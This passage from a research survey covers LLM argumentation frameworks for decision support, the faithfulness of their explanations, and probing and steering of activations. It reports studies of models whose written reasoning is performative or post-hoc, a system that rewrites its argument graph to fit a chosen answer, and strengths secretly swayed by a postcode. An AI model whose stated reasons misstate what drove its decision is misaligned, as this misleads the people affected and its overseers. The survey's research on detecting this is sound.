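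The problem persisted with a newer model. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 2,186 questions about the outcomes of debates, court cases and similar disputes. The model got 74.4% right when asked directly. ArgLLMs with a neutral start got 65.7%, and adding a second layer of arguments lowered this to 64.6%. In all six comparisons, ArgRAG, a related system that builds its graph from retrieved documents, did worse than a plain model reading the same documents. At worst, it scored 62.3% against the plain model's 78.0%.

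Han and colleagues got 78.4% with their own method, which writes arguments from the viewpoint of each speaker in the debate. However, it starts from the verdict of a separate decision model that scores 77.0% without arguments. Where that model was at least 80% confident, the arguments corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 33. With a neutral start, the method scored 74.8%, about the same as asking DeepSeek directly.

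A language model scored lower than the formula, at 75.1%, when it read the same graph, with the same strengths and starting verdict, and judged the outcome itself. So the formula seems to make better use of the arguments than a model does, and the weakness probably lies in the arguments and the strengths assigned to them.

Training can improve the strengths assigned to arguments. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this. Because DF-QuAD is differentiable, an error in the verdict can be used to adjust each strength. In the tests, Qwen3-8B labelled claims as true, false or uncertain. It scored 63.5% when asked directly and 58.5% when the label was computed from arguments whose strengths it had estimated itself. A trained scorer raised the argument-based score to 67.7%, above the 65.9% of a model trained to give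 the label directly. On a set of real-world claims, though, the best direct method scored slightly higher than the argument-based one.

### ArgEval: building the graph before the case

ArgLLMs writes new arguments for every claim, so a correction made in one case doesn't carry over to the next. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, which builds its graphs in advance. A language model reads policy documents, lists the available options, and writes arguments for and against each one. Every argument has a strength and a condition for when it applies. When a case arrives, the model only extracts the facts. A program then deletes the arguments whose conditions don't hold, much as Horty's theory ignores rules that aren't triggered, and DF-QuAD scores the remaining arguments.

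The test of ArgEval covered nine treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, and used clinical guidelines and 360 invented patients. The table shows how often each system's scores matched labels based on an oncologist's advice. The ranges cover different settings of the same system.

| System | gpt-oss-20b (%) | Qwen3-30B (%) | Output tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 87.8 | 86.3 | 5.4–6.6 |
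| ArgLLMs, adapted | 84.3–86.8 | 82.2–86.2 | 19.9–25.8 |
| ArgEval | 44.3–84.9 | 62.8–88.2 | 0.6–2.3 |

The adapted ArgLLMs was less accurate than the plain model in every setting and generated at least three times as much text. ArgEval takes by far the least compute, and its best version was more accurate than the plain model, but its worst was very inaccurate. Any flaw in a shared graph affects every patient. Unlike ArgLLMs, ArgEval did worse when the model estimated the starting score, probably because a treatment that is good in general can still be wrong for a particular patient.

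The matching rule is lenient. "Recommended" matches any score from 0.5 to 1, "maybe" any from 0.25 to 0.75, and "not recommended" any from 0 to 0.5. If the endpoints count, a system that always answered 0.5 would match every label. Dejl and colleagues also measured how well the systems ranked the treatments, which would expose such a system. The best versions of ArgEval ranked them slightly better than the plain models did.

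Because all cases share one graph, a correction made for one case can also fix others. For one patient, a version of ArgEval with middling performance ranked two unsuitable treatments above a suitable drug. The researchers adjusted some strengths and clarified the descriptions of two patient facts, which raised matches across all 360 patients from 80.1% to 87.8%. These patients differ in only five features, so a repair for one fits many others, and the gain would probably be smaller for real patients. A bank would still want this property. If it added the condition "unless the bank caused them" to the argument about missed payments, the condition would apply to every later applicant.

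### ARGORA: removing an argument and recomputing

A large graph doesn't make it obvious which arguments mattered. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARGORA*, measure this by cutting the link between an argument and whatever it supports or attacks, and then running the formula again. The influence of argument x on claim m is

Δ(x; m) = σ(m) − σ⁻ˣ(m)

where σ⁻ˣ(m) is the strength of the claim without x. In the loan example, the claim that the bank should reject falls from 0.6 to 0.2 without the missed payments, so their influence is +0.4. Without the income it rises to 0.9, so the influence of the income is −0.3. This is more informative than deleting the income and looking only at the decision, which would be a rejection either way.

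In ARGORA, several copies of a language model act as experts. Each proposes an answer and argues about the others' proposals. The system discards arguments that are too similar to earlier ones, which reduces the double counting that DF-QuAD allows. With three GPT-4o-mini experts, ARGORA scored 88.2% on questions that invite common misconceptions, against 82.6% for the best simpler method. On medical questions it scored 81.6%, slightly below a majority vote among three direct answers (82.2%).

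ARGORA's override mechanism is harder to defend. A language model that can't see the graph also judges the discussion. If it picks a different answer and is confident enough, ARGORA looks for a single link whose removal would make the graph produce that answer. The explanation was trustworthy because the answer was computed from the graph, but an override changes the graph to fit an answer already chosen. ARGORA records each override in its report, so a reader can at least discount those cases. Under DF-QuAD, overrides changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

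### Weighing without numbers

LLM-ASPIC+, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses rules and priorities instead of numerical strengths. A language model extracts the rules and priorities from a text, and a solver computes the grounded extension. However, according to Han and colleagues, the extension only guides a language model that gives the final answer, so that answer could still contradict the extension.

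In *Neurosymbolic Clinical Reasoning*, Marcos, Tzavellos and Nanda (2026) use a language model to extract evidence from medical abstracts, and leave the final step of weighing it for a particular patient to ordinary code. Their design builds on reason-based logic, which the legal theorist Jaap Hage set out in a 1997 book. If all the reasons are on one side, that side wins. If not, the code looks for reasons about how much the original reasons should count, and if those conflict too, it looks for reasons about them in turn.

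Their example is semaglutide, a weight-loss drug. The evidence is the same each time, but the verdict depends on the patient:

- **Obesity only.** The drug's effectiveness is a reason to prescribe it. Its side effects don't count against it, because nothing makes this patient especially vulnerable to them. The verdict is to prescribe.
- **Obesity and a stomach or bowel condition.** The risk of digestive side effects now counts. Evidence about the drug's effectiveness ranks higher than evidence about side effects, but the patient's vulnerability favours caution. Nothing settles the conflict, so the code returns "undecided".
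- **Obesity and a history of depression.** The same conflict arises over possible psychiatric harm. Because this harm could be extremely severe, a rule about caution applies at the third level, and the verdict is to withhold the drug.

The code can return "undecided", which is an advantage over a formula that always gives a number. But with the rules in this example, it could never prescribe the drug to a vulnerable patient, because vulnerability always offsets the ranking of the evidence and the only rule at the next level favours caution. Even a tiny risk of mild nausea would block the prescription. Marcos and colleagues present the design in a position paper and haven't yet tested it. They acknowledge that if the language model invents or misclassifies evidence, the error would carry through to the verdict.

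### Faithful by construction

Dejl and colleagues describe explanations from ArgEval and ArgLLMs as "faithful by construction". The ArgLLMs developers compare their graphs to decision trees, whose rules are a faithful explanation because the tree only applies those rules. These explanations improve on a chain of thought because anyone can repeat the calculation, and the system can't present arguments for one verdict and then give another.

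The comparison with decision trees goes too far, however, because a tree that decides loans takes in measured facts such as income, while DF-QuAD takes in a language model's judgements of how strong each argument is. Suppose the model gives the missed payments a strength of 0.5 for applicants from certain postcodes and 0.8 for everyone else. If the income has a strength of 0.6 in both cases, the claim that the bank should reject the loan ends at 0.45 for applicants from those postcodes and 0.6 for the others. Each graph records the whole calculation, so the explanation is faithful to the formula, but it leaves out the postcode, which changed the model's score.

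The strengths can also depend on the verdict, when the verdict is supposed to depend on the strengths. In the experiments by Freedman and colleagues, the scorer that reached 67.7% accuracy was worse than the untrained model at ranking arguments by quality, with a rank correlation with the expected order of 0.71 compared with 0.88. Adding training on ranking and consistency raised the correlation to 0.92, but accuracy fell to 58.4%. Freedman and colleagues suggest that noise in the synthetic training data may be partly responsible. Another possibility is that the scorer learned to recognise true claims and then gave high strengths to whatever supported them.

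Several developers now make a narrower claim. Freedman and colleagues promise "procedural faithfulness", meaning that the verdict follows from the arguments and their scores. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are "entirely internal" to the graph. *MARS* (2026) describes a malware-scoring system that applies fixed rules to a model's claims, and states that replaying the calculation doesn't reveal the model's internal reasoning. These statements are accurate, but a rejected applicant who reads "faithful" will probably expect the explanation to show how the model reasoned.

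The ArgLLMs paper also argues that because the strength of an argument is subjective, it makes more sense to check whether the strengths lead to correct verdicts than whether they match human ratings. Checking verdicts is a reasonable way to measure accuracy, but it doesn't address the worry about postcodes, since a strength can be subjective and still depend on something it shouldn't.

Their better reply is that users can see and contest the strengths. An applicant who sees a strength of 0.8 beside her missed payments can object that it is too high. But she can't see that someone with the same record got 0.5, though the bank can if it keeps the graphs and compares them.

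Some designs leave less room for hidden influences. ArgEval sets its strengths before it processes any applicant, so a postcode could affect the result only through a written condition or the extraction of facts, and a person can check both. The drawback is that nobody can foresee every detail that ought to change a strength. In the original ArgLLMs, the same model writes and scores the arguments, as *MArgE* (2025) notes. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) suggests using a separate model for scoring. If that model received only the text of each argument, the applicant's postcode couldn't influence its scores directly, though it could still influence which arguments the first model wrote.

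When the scoring model does receive the whole application, a tester can change the postcode and compare the strengths as well as the decisions. If the strength of the missed-payments argument drops from 0.8 to 0.72, the strength of the claim that the bank should reject the applicant drops only from 0.6 to 0.56. The applicant is still rejected, so comparing only the decisions would miss the change. A single small drop is weak evidence that the postcode matters, because strengths also vary for unrelated reasons. When Freedman and colleagues reworded arguments without changing their meaning, the untrained model's scores typically varied by about 0.11.

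## Reading reasons from a network's activations

An assistant that weighs income against missed payments may make the same decisions as one that ignores income whenever payments were missed. The difference might still be visible in their activations, the numbers that a network's neurons compute for each input.

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, treat each neuron as a reason that counts for or against propositions with a numerical strength. They take the mathematics from Leitgeb's theory of reasons for belief in *The Additive Logic of Epistemic Reasons*.

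### A neuron as a vector

The method starts with a finite set W of situations, called possible worlds. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, each world is an image with its correct label. A proposition is a set of worlds, so "this image shows a 3" is the set of all worlds labelled 3.

A reason x is a vector containing one number, x(w), for each world w in the set W. This number is how strongly x counts for w being the actual world. A neuron's vector lists its activations across the worlds in W, and the vector for a group of neurons is the sum of its members' vectors.

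Reasons change probabilities. If b(w) is the probability of w beforehand, the probability of a proposition A after taking x into account is

b∗x(A) = Σ_{w in A} eˣ⁽ʷ⁾ b(w) / Σ_{w in W} eˣ⁽ʷ⁾ b(w)

The strength with which x counts for A is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of new odds to old odds:

D = ½ log (new odds of A / old odds of A)

The odds of A are the probability that A is true divided by the probability that it is false. A reason that assigns +1 to every world in A and −1 to every other world multiplies these odds by e², so taking half the natural logarithm of this factor gives the reason a strength of 1.

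For example, suppose W contains four past loan applicants, all equally probable at first, and a neuron has these activations:

| Applicant | Outcome | Activation | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repaid | 2 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 2 | Repaid | 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 3 | Defaulted | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 4 | Defaulted | −1 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

The probability of repayment rises from 0.5 to 0.88, and the odds from 1 to 7.39. Half the natural logarithm of 7.39 is 1, so the neuron counts in favor of repayment with a strength of 1.

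This measure differs from Nair's measure of evidence only by a constant factor, because by Bayes' theorem the ratio of new odds to old odds equals the likelihood ratio he uses.

The strengths of two reasons needn't add up, even though their vectors do. In the earlier example, John and Bill rarely attend the same party. Suppose there is a 25% chance that only John will come, 25% that only Bill will, 2% that both will and 48% that neither will. The news that John is coming is a reason with +3 for the worlds where he comes and −3 for the others, and the news about Bill works the same way. Each piece of news alone raises the odds that exactly one of them will come from 1 to about 12, a strength of 1.2. Added together, the vectors strongly favour the world where both come, and the odds fall to about 1 in 16, a strength of −1.4. The theory therefore handles a case that a simple scale can't. The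 additive model remains disputed for reasons for action. Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* argues that the model can't accommodate both decisions that require at least one of two factors and decisions that require the two together.

### Changing the neurons

Hornischer and Leitgeb first tested the method on LeNet, a small network that classified over 99% of handwritten digits correctly. They used 1,024 labelled images as worlds. One neuron counted in favour of "this is a 3" with a strength of 2.36, enough to raise the probability of a 3 from 10% to about 93%.

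A high strength shows only that a neuron is more active on some images than on others. To find out whether the neurons affected the output, Hornischer and Leitgeb changed 20 of the 128 neurons in a hidden layer:

- **Away from the correct digit.** They took the 20 neurons that counted most strongly against the correct digit and replaced each activation a with m − 3a, where m is the neuron's average. The network stopped predicting the correct digit every time, except when the digit was 1.
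- **Towards a chosen digit.** They took the 20 neurons that counted most strongly for some other digit and set them to m − 5a. The network switched to that digit in about 60% of cases, with the exception of 3, 4 and 9.

The second result is better evidence, because a large change to any 20 neurons might disrupt a prediction but would rarely produce one particular digit out of ten.

They also trained the network to have stronger reasons by rewarding it when each output neuron counted strongly for its own digit. The success rate for producing a chosen digit rose to between 60% and 80% for every digit. With a moderate amount of noise designed to mislead it, the network classified 78.6% of images correctly, compared with 69.9% for a normally trained network. A second version of the reward raised the success rate well above 90% for every digit except one but gave no protection against the noise,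 so stronger reasons don't automatically make a network more robust.

The language-model experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has about half a billion parameters and runs on a laptop. Using 1,024 film review excerpts as worlds, Hornischer and Leitgeb looked for neurons that counted in favor of a review being positive or negative. They then tested the neurons on 500 other excerpts. The model classified 91.2% of these correctly, and changing ten neurons in the last layer flipped 97.9% of the correct "positive" answers and 98.6% of the correct "negative" ones.

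These rates are impressive, but the last layer comes immediately before the output, so its neurons may encode the answer the model is about to give rather than anything that led to it. An applicant who learned that a neuron in the last layer of a loan assistant counts for "reject" would learn little beyond the fact of the rejection. Hornischer and Leitgeb acknowledge that they aimed for breadth and that larger models and harder tasks still need testing.

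The strengths also don't measure influence. In many networks, including LeNet, one can multiply a hidden neuron's activations by ten and divide its outgoing connection weights by ten without changing any output. In the loan example, this would raise the neuron's strength from 1 to 10 without changing its effect on the decision. To find out which neurons matter, a tester has to change them and see how the output changes.

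### Connecting neurons to stated reasons

The loan assistant's justification cites missed payments, whereas this method assigns strengths to neurons. A tester could connect the two in three steps:

1. Collect applications and find the neurons that count most strongly for the proposition "this applicant has missed payments".
2. Change those neurons and measure how the probability of rejection changes.
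3. Compare the result with what the justification implies.

The same steps could distinguish the assistant that weighs income from the one that ignores it. In the first, changing the income neurons should affect the neurons that favour approval, even when the missed payments settle the decision. In the second, the same change should not affect those neurons when payments were missed. Nobody appears to have tried this on a written justification.

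In the first step, the tester can easily mistake the hidden influence for the stated reason. If most applicants from certain postcodes have missed payments, a neuron that responds only to those postcodes will also count for "missed payments". To avoid this, W should include many applications from people in those postcodes who paid on time and many from people elsewhere who didn't.

Undercutting is harder to represent, because the method, as applied to neurons, only adds vectors. Suppose the missed payments have the vector x. A fault in the bank's system could cancel this reason if the fault had the vector −x, but an equally strong reason to lend would have the same effect. And if the system failed but the applicant had missed no payments, −x would remain as a reason to lend to her. Hornischer and Leitgeb describe weakening a reason as multiplying its vector by a number, so multiplying by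 zero would model exclusion better. But they give no rule for when one neuron multiplies another's vector.

A tester could still look for undercutting by changing the missed-payments neurons in applications with and without the bank's fault. If the fault outweighs the missed payments, changing those neurons should affect the probability of rejection in both cases. If the fault cancels the missed payments as a reason, the effect should disappear when the fault is present.

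### Whether the answer comes before the reasoning

Researchers have done more work on the simpler question of whether a model has settled on its answer before it writes its reasons. They usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from its activations.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe that reads a model's activations with a second language model that reads only the chain of thought so far. It measures how quickly each one's accuracy rises as the chain progresses. A difference near zero between the two rates means that the answer became readable in the text about as quickly as in the activations. A large difference suggests what is called performative reasoning in the paper, in which the model keeps deliberating in writing after it has settled on an answer.

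| Model | General knowledge questions | Graduate-level science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On the general knowledge questions, the probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's answer stayed at or above 90% throughout 215 of 522 chains. In one of them, the model wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence barely changed.

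Other chains recorded real changes. On a question about Python, the probe's prediction changed at about the point where the model identified the question as being about Python 3 rather than Python 2. Reconsiderations and other changes of direction were about twice as common per step in chains where the probe wasn't confident throughout as in chains where it was, so they don't seem to be merely stylistic.

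In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) probed five smaller models just before they began to reason. The probes were scored by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They reached at least 0.98 on tasks that involved spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped most. Pushing the models' activations towards the opposite answer often changed the answer, and did so more effectively than pushing equally hard in an unrelated direction.

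The reasoning that accompanied the wrong answers often either contained an invented premise from which the answer followed, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player", or drew a conclusion that didn't follow from its true premises. A support checker would catch the second failure, but it would catch the first only if it also checked the facts. Cox and colleagues had little success changing the answers of the one reasoning model they tried. Their method acted on the words of the final answer too, so it may have partly bypassed the reasoning.

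Probes can also detect a model's decision to act before it writes any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes at that point to predict whether two reasoning models would call an external tool, with an AUC above 0.9. At the strongest settings, pushing the activations reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the task and the direction of the push. In one case, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B first explained that it couldn't play music. After the push, it reasoned that the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

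Some decisions form later. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) finds that decisions to refuse a request were mostly fixed after the first 20% of the reasoning. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026), by contrast, reports that models are often uncertain at first and decide as they reason. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes did no better than a prediction from the text alone through the first three quarters of the reasoning (0.64 to 0.68, compared with 0.63), then reached 0.976 at the end. The final figure may be misleading, because a probe placed after the reasoning may be reading an answer the model has just written.

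The comparison with the text matters for early probes too. If nearly everyone with two missed payments is rejected, a probe that detects missed payments will predict the assistant's decision before the assistant has made one. Even if the assistant has already decided, its stated reasons may be accurate, so the tester still has to find out what the decision was based on.

### Whether an internal cause is a reason

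Suppose a tester shows that certain neurons respond to missed payments, and that changing those neurons' activations reverses the assistant's decision to reject an applicant. People disagree about whether the missed payments are then the assistant's reason for the rejection or only a cause of it.

Leitgeb's theory concerns normative reasons for belief, which it takes to be facts, and specifies how a rational believer's probabilities ought to respond to them. A neuron's activation can be such a fact for an observer, who may treat it as evidence that an image shows a 3. A column of mercury is evidence of the temperature in the same way, but the thermometer has no reasons. The experiments that change neurons show that the activation helps to cause the output. Neither the activation's value as evidence nor its causal role shows that the network takes anything to count in favour of its answer,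 and Leitgeb's theory doesn't settle whether it does.

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that explanations of opaque models should be understood as causal. Some philosophers hold that motivating reasons are causes or dispositions of the right kind, but Graff finds it unclear how an opaque model's states could ground the normative attitudes these reasons involve. Others hold that a reason explanation shows a decision in a favourable light from the decision-maker's own perspective. This requires the decision-maker to have recognisable concerns and beliefs, which Graff thinks these models lack.

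Schmidt, Baum and colleagues are more hopeful. They use a case where a person and a system disagree to examine how reason explanations might be made to fit AI systems. Marchettoni (2025) argues in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* that an AI system can qualify as a rational agent if it can take part in giving and asking for reasons, however complex its network is. On this view, whether the loan assistant has reasons depends less on its neurons than on how it responds to challenges, for example by withdrawing the rejection when it learns of the bank's fault.

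Graff's position seems safer for interpreting activations. An applicant who suspects her postcode counted against her needs to know whether it affected the decision, and a causal answer is enough for that. Calling the postcode the assistant's "reason" also suggests that the assistant regarded it as a good ground for refusing her, which the neurons don't show. Graff also warns that such language could create false expectations and lead people to rely on these systems too much.
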